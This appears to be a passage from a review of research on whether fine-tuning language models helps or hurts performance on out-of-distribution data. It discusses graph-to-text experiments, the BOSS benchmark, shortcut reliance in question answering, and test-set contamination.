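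This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from a difference in scoring. Classification used forced choice among the permitted labels, so a fine-tuned model could lose marks for wording or format only when it wrote text. For example, one SciQ passage says that archaea live everywhere on Earth, and the reference question, which misspells "archaea", is "Where do archea live?" "Where on Earth can archaea be found?" is just as good, but it shares only the word "where" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.18. It would be fairer to have people judge the questions and summaries, or to have the model write its labels freely.

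The fine-tuned models also gained little from worked examples, whereas untuned Llama-2 generally improved with more of them. If the examples show the new dataset's style, the untuned model can adopt it while the fine-tuned one keeps writing in the style of XSum. That would be a loss of flexibility, and a case of the format specialisation that Wang and colleagues described, but it would not mean that the model had become worse at understanding articles.

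Another result suggests that learning to summarise did not broadly harm the model. After fine-tuning on XSum, a summarisation dataset, it did much better than untuned Llama-2 on MNLI, a test of inference. The model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews did worse than untuned Llama-2 on the same test.

#### The training settings

Some of the loss may come from the high learning rate. Yang and colleagues trained their models for two epochs at a rate of 0.002, while Lorandi and Belz used 0.0002 to train a model of the same size with LoRA. Full fine-tuning usually needs an even lower rate. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning, but 0.002 is high for either. Smaller updates might have preserved more of Llama-2's ability to write in other styles. The high rate alone doesn't explain why classification held up, although picking the more probable of two labels may still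 work after damage that would spoil a whole sentence.

The experimenters also capped every output at 60 tokens, which probably cut off some of the longer summaries that CNN/DailyMail calls for. The cap applied to both models, so it makes the scores less informative but doesn't obviously favour either. More importantly, the experiment used Llama-2, which dates from 2023, and scored written text only with ROUGE-L. The result needs repeating on newer models, with a score that measures content.

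#### Worked examples during training

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried putting one or two worked examples before each training input. Scores on the XSum and SocialIQA test sets stayed level or rose slightly, and scores on new datasets were better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained with one example beat untuned Llama-2 on PeerRead, but the model trained with two examples still scored below it on SciQ.

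They suggest that the method works because it changes the model less. Weights changed about 7% less on average than with ordinary fine-tuning on SocialIQA, and 20% less on XSum. This is weak support, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than changes in the model's answers did. Training with examples may instead teach the model to imitate the style of whatever examples are in its prompt, which would raise its ROUGE-L score on any new dataset.

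In classification, ordinary fine-tuning generally did better than this method on both familiar and new data. The examples in a classification prompt show all the possible labels, so the model may have learned to copy one instead of using the input.

### Turning graphs into text

Knowledge graphs make it easier to check content, because a list of triples specifies what the text should include. The standard dataset, WebNLG, pairs small graphs from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, with short texts that online workers wrote to match. The English training data cover 16 categories, such as airports, astronauts and food. The test set has 490 graphs made entirely of familiar entities and relations, 393 with new entities, and 896 from categories not in the training data.

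These unseen categories were an early test of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Li and Liang, who introduced prefix-tuning in 2021, reported that their method did better than full fine-tuning on these categories. Their result fits the idea that freezing a model's weights protects its general abilities, but Awadalla and colleagues later found no such advantage in question answering.

In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph-to-text Generation Models for English and Russian*, Nikiforovskaya and Gardent (2024) built new OOD test sets for both languages. WebNLG's Russian training data cover only nine categories, so they used the other seven for testing and hired translators to put the texts into Russian. They also took graphs from KELM, a dataset based on Wikidata whose texts were written by a fine-tuned T5 model. They paid people to check each pair of graph and text, because many didn't match. Of 3,800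 pairs with both new entities and new relations, 1,312 passed.

In *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs*, Song, Soto Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested models fine-tuned on WebNLG. All of them scored lower on the new sets, by 5 to 20 BLEU points in English and 31 to 45 in Russian. The two that dropped least in English were Control Prefixes, which they describe as a form of prefix-tuning that also uses information about the input, and T5-base with ordinary fine-tuning. Prefix-tuning therefore had no clear advantage. The test was a little unfair to Control Prefixes, though, because that model normally uses the category of each graph, and for KELM the researchers gave it the same placeholder every time.

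How hard a graph was to put into words also affected the results. Scores mostly fell as the share of unfamiliar entities and relations in a graph rose, but they recovered when that share passed 90%. Almost half of the graphs above 90% contain only one triple, which is easy to put into words.

Nikiforovskaya then read the five lowest-scoring outputs from each model on each set, 320 in all. Sometimes a model carried over a phrase from another topic, such as writing that a building "was born" on a certain date. These errors were more common when the relations or categories were new. But some of the worst-scoring outputs were good descriptions that paraphrased the reference.

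### A fine-tuned model against a prompted one

*Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation* (Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting on these Russian sets. The fine-tuned model was Interno, a version of FRED-T5, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Russian text. The prompted model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its prompt contained four examples from WebNLG's Russian training data, chosen because their relations were similar to those in the input. It also included either Russian names for the entities and relations, where Wikidata had them, or related sentences from Russian Wikipedia.

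They also made a new set, NG500, with 472 graphs about subjects such as airlines, chemicals and diseases. Only three of its 50 relations appear in WebNLG's training data. The last three columns of the table are BLEU scores.

| Test set | References per graph | Interno, fine-tuned | Llama with names | Llama with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, seen | 2.5 | 53.67 | 32.15 | 31.03 |
| WebNLG, new entities | 2.9 | 23.58 | 30.09 | 31.95 |
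| WebNLG, new categories | 2.9 | 24.62 | 25.76 | 24.57 |
| KELM, new entities | 1 | 17.74 | 21.36 | 19.50 |
| KELM, new entities and relations | 1 | 16.10 | 16.19 | 17.22 |
| NG500 | 1 | 14.75 | 20.54 | 20.54 |

The fine-tuned model led by more than 20 BLEU points on seen data but trailed Llama with names on all five unseen sets. Nikiforovskaya and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalises poorly. Two of the five differences are small, and one, at 0.09 points, is too small to be meaningful because Llama chooses its words partly at random. But Llama with names also scored higher on chrF++ and BERTScore on all five sets, so the overall direction doesn't depend on BLEU.

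The number of references also affects BLEU, since an output can match any of them, so scores on KELM and NG500 would be lower than on WebNLG even if the texts were equally good. But the number of references can't explain the fine-tuned model's drop on WebNLG's unseen sets, which have slightly more references per graph than the seen set.

#### What human readers preferred

Three native speakers of Russian compared the three systems on 150 graphs, 50 from each of the groups in the next table. For each graph, they saw the graph and the three texts, and picked the texts closest to and farthest from the data, and the most and least fluent texts. A system earned 3 points for coming first, 1 for second and 0 for last. Each score is the system's points divided by the maximum possible, so three equally good systems would each get about 0.44.

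| | Seen WebNLG | Unseen WebNLG and KELM | NG500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: Interno | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Faithfulness: Llama with names | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness: Llama with Wikipedia | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Fluency: Interno | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fluency: Llama with names | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Fluency: Llama with Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

On seen graphs, the readers only slightly preferred the fine-tuned model, even though it led by more than 20 BLEU points. Much of that lead probably came from matching WebNLG's wording, so using BLEU alone to measure the gap between seen and unseen data would overestimate how much quality the model lost.

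But the readers also found a real loss on NG500, where they rated the fine-tuned model far below the others. One graph in that set describes the drug guanethidine by its chemical formula and several codes. The fine-tuned model used part of a code as the drug's name, repeated another code, and added that the drug was suitable for internal and external use, which the graph doesn't mention. Llama with names listed all the facts in one rather clumsy sentence.

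The readers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.16 and 0.23 for the four questions. A small difference such as 0.48 against 0.42 is therefore weak evidence, but 0.22 against 0.61 is probably too large to be chance.

#### Other differences between the systems

Developers can use the comparison to choose which of these systems to run on unfamiliar graphs. It is much weaker evidence of the effect of fine-tuning, because Llama has almost five times as many parameters as FRED-T5 and different pre-training. Measuring that effect would require an untuned FRED-T5 or a fine-tuned Llama, and the study has neither.

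The Russian names also matter. Interno had learned from inputs that included Russian names for entities and relations, which WebNLG supplies for its seen test set. For the unseen sets, the experimenters had to look the names up in Wikidata. They found them for only 12% of the items in NG500 and for less than 60% in every other unseen set. This table shows how the fine-tuned model scored with and without the names.

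| Test set | No names | Names where available |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, seen | 24.59 | 53.67 |
| WebNLG, new entities | 22.43 | 23.58 |
| WebNLG, new categories | 23.02 | 24.62 |

The gap between seen and unseen WebNLG graphs is only about 2 points when the model isn't given the names, but 30 points when it is. The model may have learned to use names well only in familiar kinds of graph, or it may have been given too few names for the unseen graphs. Supplying complete, checked names for the unseen graphs would show which.

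Llama's scores depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 8.80 on NG500 with random English examples and no names, well below the fine-tuned model's 14.75, but 21.51 with Russian examples chosen for similar relations. Nikiforovskaya and colleagues compared 11 prompting set-ups on the same test sets they used for the final comparison, which somewhat favours prompting. Still, anybody who wanted Russian text would probably use Russian examples, so the higher score is reasonable to report.

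NG500's references have a more direct bias. According to the study, people produced them by editing Russian texts from the best prompting set-up, Llama with names. Llama would then get a higher BLEU score for phrases that the editors left unchanged. *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs* describes what appears to be the same set of 472 graphs, but in its account the prompted model wrote English texts, people corrected them, a program translated them, and native speakers edited the translations. If so, the references would contain less of Llama's Russian wording. The human ratings avoid this problem because the readers compared each text with the graph, so they are the best evidence that the fine-tuned model actually did worse on NG500.

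### Facts that aren't true

Altered facts, like the random identifiers described in the last section, can show whether a model uses its input or relies on memory. The GEM 2024 shared task, a competition in generating text from data, provided two sets of graphs, each in three versions. Lorandi and Belz, who took part, describe how the organisers made these versions. The examples here are invented.

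| Version | How it is made | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Triples taken from WebNLG or Wikidata | (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) |
| Counterfactual | Real entities swapped for others of the same class | (Marie Curie, born in, Nairobi) |
| Fictional | Names invented by a language model | (Orla Venn, born in, Tarrowby) |

If the triple gives Curie's birthplace as Nairobi and the model writes Warsaw, the model has relied on what it memorized in training instead of the triple. The fictional version removes this conflict and tests whether the model can write about names that were not in its training data.

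The most useful figure for a test of fine-tuning would be how much training changes the drop in performance from factual to counterfactual inputs. A smaller drop would suggest that the model had learned to follow its input, and a larger one that it had learned to rely on familiar facts. Calculating this change requires human judges or some other check of content, because the organisers provided no reference texts. Lorandi and Belz could extract references from WebNLG for only one of the six sets, the factual one. The 52.3 BLEU they report for their fine-tuned model therefore comes from ordinary WebNLG data and doesn't show how well the model would handle altered facts.

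*Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs* cites earlier work by Axelsson and Skantze, who found that ChatGPT's texts tended to be better when the facts were available on the web.

### Counting errors before and after

A study from August 2026 comes closer to testing fine-tuning itself, and uses no reference texts. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen3 on about 40,000 English WebNLG pairs. They tested each model on 100 inputs from each of five domains, before and after fine-tuning. The domains were descriptions of Wikidata entities, ice hockey reports, weather forecasts, phone specifications and chart captions.

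The new inputs were in JSON, Markdown or CSV. The experimenters converted the WebNLG graphs to the same formats before training, so an unfamiliar format shouldn't be the main cause of any drop in performance. GPT-5.1 compared each text with its input and marked errors such as wrong facts and claims that couldn't be verified from the input. The table shows the average number of errors per text.

| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
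|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, before | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| 1.7 billion, after | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| 8 billion, before | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 8 billion, after | 0.17 | 0.16 | 5.21 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
| 32 billion, before | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 32 billion, after | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning made the smallest model worse in four of the five domains, but it made the 8-billion-parameter model better in three and the largest model better in four. These results fit the view that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the strength of the base model, which Ren and colleagues also found with mathematical reasoning. They are the clearest evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on written text generally lowers OOD performance.

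The type of input also mattered. All three models improved on Wikidata descriptions, the domain most like WebNLG. Weather forecasts are much harder because the average input has about 3,300 tokens and the model has to summarise it instead of stating every fact. Training on WebNLG's short graphs gives no practice at summarising long inputs. But similarity to WebNLG doesn't fully explain the results, because the two larger models also improved greatly on ice hockey.

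All three models got worse on phones. Song and colleagues suggest that the untuned models had already learned a lot about phones in pre-training, and that fine-tuning made them follow the data too closely. This explanation doesn't fit the scores very well, because the judge counted errors by comparing the output with the data, and a model that followed the data closely should have made fewer.

#### Can the error counts be trusted?

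An automatic judge can be biased, so the experimenters also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge and had people mark 240 outputs. GPT-5.1's ranking of the systems had a correlation above 0.90 with the human ranking. The human markers agreed well about wrong facts but poorly about which statements were misleading or impossible to check.

A bigger concern is that a model can reduce its errors by writing less. Song and colleagues checked how much of the input each text covered, but only for the small models and the best large one, so they didn't compare coverage before and after fine-tuning for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. Some of these models' improvement could come from shorter or less informative texts. Reporting errors per fact covered, alongside errors per text, would show whether it does.

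#### Training a small model on a larger one's texts

The study mainly proposes a way to improve the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A larger model fine-tuned on WebNLG generates texts for data from the five domains, and the small model trains on these texts. The experimenters also created more training examples by removing parts of the inputs and altering some values.

| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
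|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Trained on the larger model's texts, 100 inputs per domain | 0.25 | 0.26 | 6.78 | 1.38 | 3.94 |
| The same, with the added examples | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

With the added examples, the small model made fewer errors than before in every domain, and its texts covered more of the input than those of the untuned model. Nobody had to write reference texts. However, the training inputs came from the same sources as the test inputs, so the test inputs were no longer OOD. The result shows that a small model can learn to write accurately about these domains when it is trained on them, which training on WebNLG alone had not achieved.

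## Whether the test datasets measure generalisation

All three views rest on scores from out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Researchers usually take a high score to mean that a model has learned the task itself, not just patterns specific to its fine-tuning data. But a model can also score high because the test dataset closely resembles the fine-tuning data, because the same shortcuts work on both, or because its pre-training data included the test questions.

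### How BOSS chose its datasets

Yuan and colleagues built BOSS because they thought earlier researchers had mostly picked OOD datasets by popularity. SST and IMDb, for example, are a common pair in sentiment analysis, but both consist of film reviews. BOSS covers five tasks, with one in-distribution (ID) training set and three OOD sets for each. The selection had three steps:

1. For training, the researchers picked a large and varied dataset, such as Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product.
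2. They measured how similar the datasets were. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they compared the averages for whole datasets. Identical averages would score 100, and SST and IMDb scored 84.6. They avoided candidates that were very similar to the training set, and took at most one dataset from each source.
3. They fine-tuned a model on the training set, tested it on the candidates, and favoured those on which it did worst.

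This table shows the candidate test datasets for question answering. The F1 scores are for a T5 model fine-tuned on SQuAD, which scored 93.1 on SQuAD itself.

| Candidate | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | Yes |
| TriviaQA | 75.7 | 73.2 | No |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | No |
| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 74.1 | No |
| SearchQA | 69.2 | 37.5 | Yes |
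| NewsQA | 52.0 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SquadShifts | 42.8 | 89.0 | No |

Similarity to SQuAD was a poor guide to difficulty. SquadShifts was the least similar dataset and by far the easiest, while AdversarialQA was the most similar and the second hardest. The similarity measure compares only the passages, which SquadShifts changes while keeping the same method of writing questions. AdversarialQA keeps similar passages but changes how the questions are written. At least for this task, the way people wrote the questions seems to affect difficulty more than the subject of the text. The researchers kept AdversarialQA despite its similarity because its purpose is to expose weaknesses in SQuAD models.

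A dataset chosen for its difficulty can be hard for reasons that have little to do with the skill under test. In ContractNLI, one of the BOSS datasets for inference, the model has to judge statements about legal contracts. The contracts average about 1,700 words, while the texts in the training set, MNLI, average about 20. The fine-tuned T5 scored 37.1%. Two untuned models both scored exactly 46.29%, probably because each gave every item the same label. The fine-tuned model's low score may therefore be due more to the length of the contracts than to a poor grasp of inference.

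Results on difficult datasets also overestimate the usual loss. The researchers selected the BOSS datasets for causing large drops, so a developer shouldn't expect a drop as large as the BOSS average on an ordinary new dataset.

### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare small models fine-tuned on in-distribution data with large models that were only prompted. They concluded that fine-tuning a small model is better for in-distribution data and in-context learning with a large model is better for out-of-distribution data. The prompts for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, used worked examples from SQuAD. These are the F1 scores for question answering.

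| | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small T5, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| Text-davinci-003, worked examples | 82.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| T5-3B, zero-shot | 46.6 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 13.4 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |

Across all five tasks, text-davinci-003 with worked examples scored below the small fine-tuned models on every ID set and above them on nine of the 15 OOD sets. The choice of datasets probably helped text-davinci-003, because BOSS selected the OOD sets partly for a fine-tuned model's poor scores on them, then used the same sets to compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones. The comparison left out TriviaQA and HotpotQA, on which the fine-tuned T5 did much better. It would be fairer to choose the hard sets using a model that is not in the final comparison, or without looking at scores.

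Text-davinci-003 has its largest lead in question answering, 32 points, on SearchQA. Memorisation may also explain part of this lead, because SearchQA's questions and answers come from a public website about the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which of their datasets are unfamiliar to large models.

The two T5-3B rows are better evidence about fine-tuning because they compare the same model with and without it. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on 13 of the 15 OOD sets, which is a good result, but its zero-shot scores were very low. It scored zero on every entity-recognition set before fine-tuning, so some of the gain must come from learning to answer in a usable form.

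BOSS supports different views among the three, depending on the dataset. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of their models, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of trainable weights, and plotted OOD scores against ID scores. In sentiment analysis, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores. In question answering, they rose slowly at first and then much faster. In inference, they fell before they rose. On AdvCivil, a set of online comments that a program had altered to fool toxicity detectors, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The researchers removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines, so the exact shapes are uncertain. Someone who tested on only one dataset would conclude that OOD scores follow ID scores if it contained tweets, or that fine-tuning narrows a model if it was AdvCivil.

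### Shortcuts that datasets share

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on an OOD dataset if the shortcut works there too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using ten question-answering models fine-tuned on SQuAD.

They looked at five known shortcuts. One is to pick an answer that is close to words from the question. For the question "When did Marie Curie move to Paris?", a model can find the date in "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891" just by looking next to "Paris". The shortcut is less useful if the passage contains "In 1891, after several years of work as a governess, Marie Curie moved to Paris", because the date is further away.

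The method for measuring reliance on a shortcut comes from Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*:

1. A program measures the relevant feature of every question in SQuAD's validation set. Here it counts the words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. The experimenters split the questions at a cut-off, so that the shortcut works for one group and fails for the other. They try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the largest difference in scores.
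3. They draw 800 questions at random from each group and score the model on them, and do this 100 times.
4. They subtract the top of the range of scores in the worse group from the bottom of the range in the better group.

In a made-up example, a model might score between 88% and 92% when the answer is close to the question's words and between 77% and 83% when it isn't. The measure is deliberately conservative, so the model's reliance would be the gap between the two ranges, 88 − 83 = 5 points, although the averages differ by about 10. Štefánik and colleagues convert the result into a relative drop in accuracy.

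Questions for which a shortcut fails may also be harder for people. Mikula and colleagues therefore applied the same test to SQuAD's human annotators. If a model's score drops no more than the annotators' score does on these questions, the drop is not evidence that the model uses the shortcut. They also warn that a model can appear less reliant on a shortcut because it has become worse at the easy group, where the shortcut works, so the reliance figure should be reported with the score on the hard group.

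Averaged over the five shortcuts, the relative drop ranged from 3.6% for a large ELECTRA model to 7.2% for BERT-base. Štefánik and colleagues then ranked the ten models by this drop and compared the ranking with the one that each test set produced. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts, always on SQuAD's questions.

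| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

With only ten models, the differences among the top four rows mean little, but the bottom two agreed with the shortcut ranking much less than SQuAD's own test set did. Testing on Natural Questions was therefore less useful for finding models that avoid these shortcuts than testing only on SQuAD. BOSS's rules led to the wrong choice here, keeping SearchQA because it was difficult and rejecting TriviaQA because it was similar to SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of SearchQA and Natural Questions explains the low agreement. SearchQA's passages, for instance, contain markers between web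 snippets, and a model's score may depend mostly on how well it handles them.

The last column gives evidence that datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on the OOD sets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, and the scores of those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA dropped about five times as much as the SQuAD-trained model's. The size of that difference is less certain than its direction, because SQuAD's questions were unlike those the TriviaQA and SearchQA models were trained on, and any extra difficulty may lower a model's score more when it is already performing poorly. Earlier experiments in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) also suggest some overlap. Of three shortcuts, the position of the answer in the passage generally did most to make both SQuAD and Natural Questions easy to learn.

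Mikula and colleagues tried training methods that discourage particular shortcuts. Several of these reduced a model's reliance on a shortcut but lowered its OOD scores, while in other cases reliance and OOD scores both rose. This may be because some shortcuts work on both SQuAD and the OOD sets, so a model that relies on them less can score lower.

OOD scores are still meaningful despite these shortcuts. The large ELECTRA model matched the reference answer exactly on 89% of SQuAD questions and 48% of TriviaQA questions, a far bigger difference than its 3.6% average reliance on shortcuts could produce. The known shortcuts matter most when comparing models with similar scores. T5-large scored highest on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its average reliance on shortcuts was 4.7%, against 3.6% for the ELECTRA model. There may also be unidentified shortcuts, which this method can't detect.

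### Whether success on one test set predicts success on another

Using several OOD sets protects against relying on a misleading one, but a single set would be enough if a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, researchers tested whether this holds for natural language inference. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2, two families of open models, on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and scored each model at intervals during training on the dataset it was trained on and seven others.

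A simple correlation between scores on two OOD sets would be misleading. Both scores tend to rise as the model learns the task, so they rise together even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers used partial correlation to remove this effect. The example below shows how this works for two OOD sets, A and B, using invented scores from four points in one training run.

| ID score | A, actual | A, predicted | A, residual | B, actual | B, predicted | B, residual |
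|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 54 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 70 | 57 | 59 | −2 | 54 | 53 | +1 |
| 80 | 62 | 64 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 90 | 71 | 69 | +2 | 58 | 59 | −1 |

1. Fit a line that predicts the score on A from the ID score, and another for B. In this example, the line for A is 24 + 0.5 × ID.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual score. What remains is the residual, which shows how much better or worse the model did than its ID score would suggest.
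3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for A and the residuals for B.

The ordinary correlation between A and B is about 0.8, which looks like strong agreement. The partial correlation is −1. Whenever the model did better than expected on A, it did worse than expected on B. (A residual is much like effective robustness, except that the line comes from one model at different stages of training instead of from many models.)

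The real experiments showed no stable pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the results more consistent.

The scores also varied widely. This table shows accuracy for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

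| Test set | What it contains | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Sentences about image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten kinds of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | School science questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs for which simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
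| WNLI | Sentences that turn on what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Pairs with similar words but often different meanings | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Whether OPT-30B appears to generalise depends on the test set, since it does well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS. The choice of test set can also reverse a comparison between models. OPT beats OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but loses by 20 on PAWS.

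The lack of a pattern is less conclusive than these scores. OPT stayed close to 50% on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI at every size. When a model is guessing, its residuals are mostly noise and can't correlate reliably with anything, so some of the inconsistency may come from tests that were too hard for the model. The study also covers only inference, because the researchers found too few dedicated OOD sets for other tasks. Results may be more consistent for question answering, where Awadalla and colleagues found a clear trend across 15 datasets, although their trend is for averages.

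### When the model has already seen the test

Contamination can affect the base model's score, the fine-tuned model's score or both. Suppose that, without contamination, fine-tuning raises a model's out-of-distribution score from 50 to 60, and that leaked test questions can add 8 points to either score.

| Scores that the leak raises | Before | After | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 60 | +10 |
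| Only the "before" score | 58 | 60 | +2 |
| Only the "after" score | 50 | 68 | +18 |
| Both | 58 | 68 | +10 |

If the leak raises the scores before and after fine-tuning equally, both scores are too high, but the difference between them is still correct. The difference is wrong when fine-tuning increases or reduces the leak's effect on the score, and experiments have found both.

*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models whose pre-training data contained test items scored too high on programming tasks when tested directly, but lost this advantage after large-scale fine-tuning. Comparing the two scores would therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning improved the models.

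Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found the opposite. They took two copies of each of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and continued pre-training each copy on 25 billion tokens. For one copy, the first 2 billion tokens included the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of Python tasks, with each question appearing five times. The other copy was trained without these questions. By the end of this training, the two copies scored about the same on both tests.

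The experimenters then trained both copies on clean data for the same tasks, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). The copy with the leak pulled ahead by more than 2 points in nearly every case, and by as many as 4. After SFT, it did better only on the leaked tests. After RL, it also did somewhat better on two related tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that RL turned the leaked material into real skill. That is less clear for GSMPlus, because its questions are altered versions of GSM8K questions and remembering the originals might also help.

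The individual gaps are small. For two models that each get about half of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The gaps are more convincing together than individually, because almost all are in the same direction. The two studies used different models and different amounts of fine-tuning, either of which could explain why they disagree. A researcher therefore can't assume that a leak cancels out, or even know in which direction it shifts the result.

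The effect of leaked test questions also depends on how often they appear in the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect mostly faded as pre-training continued, but it remained detectable for questions repeated 144 times. It also seemed to remain for the questions with the fewest repeats, though not for those in between. The experimenters suspect that the least-repeated questions were easier, which shows how hard it is to distinguish a small leak from ordinary variation.

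Test questions can also leak into the fine-tuning set, especially when a developer collects the data from the web. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the training record would not reveal the leak, because the loss falls and the test score rises as they would if the model were improving.

#### What detection can show

Some studies don't check whether their test sets are out-of-distribution (OOD) for the models they use. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, states that it assumes its test sets are.

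Where developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the test questions. OLMo2's training data are public, but the researchers who tested the model on inference found that searching so much text was more work than they had expected. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases and translations, and Kocyigit and Yildirim cite evidence that these can raise scores too.

When the training data isn't public, researchers have to test the model itself for signs that it has seen the test items. One method is to give the model the start of a test item and check whether it can complete the rest word for word. Another, Min-K%++, uses the words in a test item that the model rates least probable. If even those words have fairly high probabilities, the model has probably seen the text. The OPT and OLMo2 study tried both kinds of check, with mostly inconclusive results.

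A model that recites a test question has almost certainly trained on it, but it may also have learned something from questions it can't recite. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, the leak would have seemed harmless if only the two base models' scores had been compared, because its effect appeared only after fine-tuning. Anyone checking for contamination should therefore test the fine-tuned model as well as the base model.

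#### What new test data cost

Questions written after a model's pre-training ended can't have been part of it. Yuan and colleagues consider change over time the only difference between training and test data that anyone can confirm for large models. But measuring a score near 50% to within 2 points either way takes about 2,400 questions, which is 200 hours of work if each one takes five minutes to write and check. Much of the work can also be wasted. In one of the new graph-to-text sets, human checkers accepted only about a third of the pairs.

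Publishing the test questions lets other researchers check the result, but it also lets later models train on them. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but readers then have to trust the score. As a compromise, researchers can publish some of the questions and keep a matching set private. If a later model does much better on the published set, it was probably trained on those questions.

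A program can produce fictional facts and random identifiers in any quantity, but they can't test whether a model can correctly answer questions about real medicine or history.

### Choosing test sets

An imperfect OOD test can still reveal failures. Leaks and shared shortcuts mostly push scores up, so a model that does badly in spite of them probably has a real weakness. OPT-30B's 49.7% on PAWS is therefore useful information whether or not PAWS was in its pre-training data. Low scores generally deserve more trust than high ones, with the important exception of those caused by a dataset's different conventions or awkward format. Human scores help to rule this out. If people who know only the training set's instructions also do badly on the new set, the problem probably lies in the conventions.

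Yu and colleagues argue that no model can cope with every kind of shift, so a test should aim to find where a model works and where it fails. That calls for several test sets that differ from the training data in known ways. For a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a sound selection might contain:

- held-out SQuAD questions, for the ID score;
- SquadShifts, where only the text changes;
- TriviaQA or NewsQA, where the questions come from elsewhere and the scores agree fairly well with reliance on shortcuts;
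- AdversarialQA, with its score kept out of any average;
- the SQuAD questions for which each known shortcut fails;
- a few hundred new questions of the kind that the model's users will ask, written after its pre-training ended and kept private.

The last set is small enough for one team to write, and 600 questions would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. It also matters most to a developer, because a model that will answer search queries needs to be tested on them, even though Natural Questions, which consists of search queries, is poor at detecting shortcuts.

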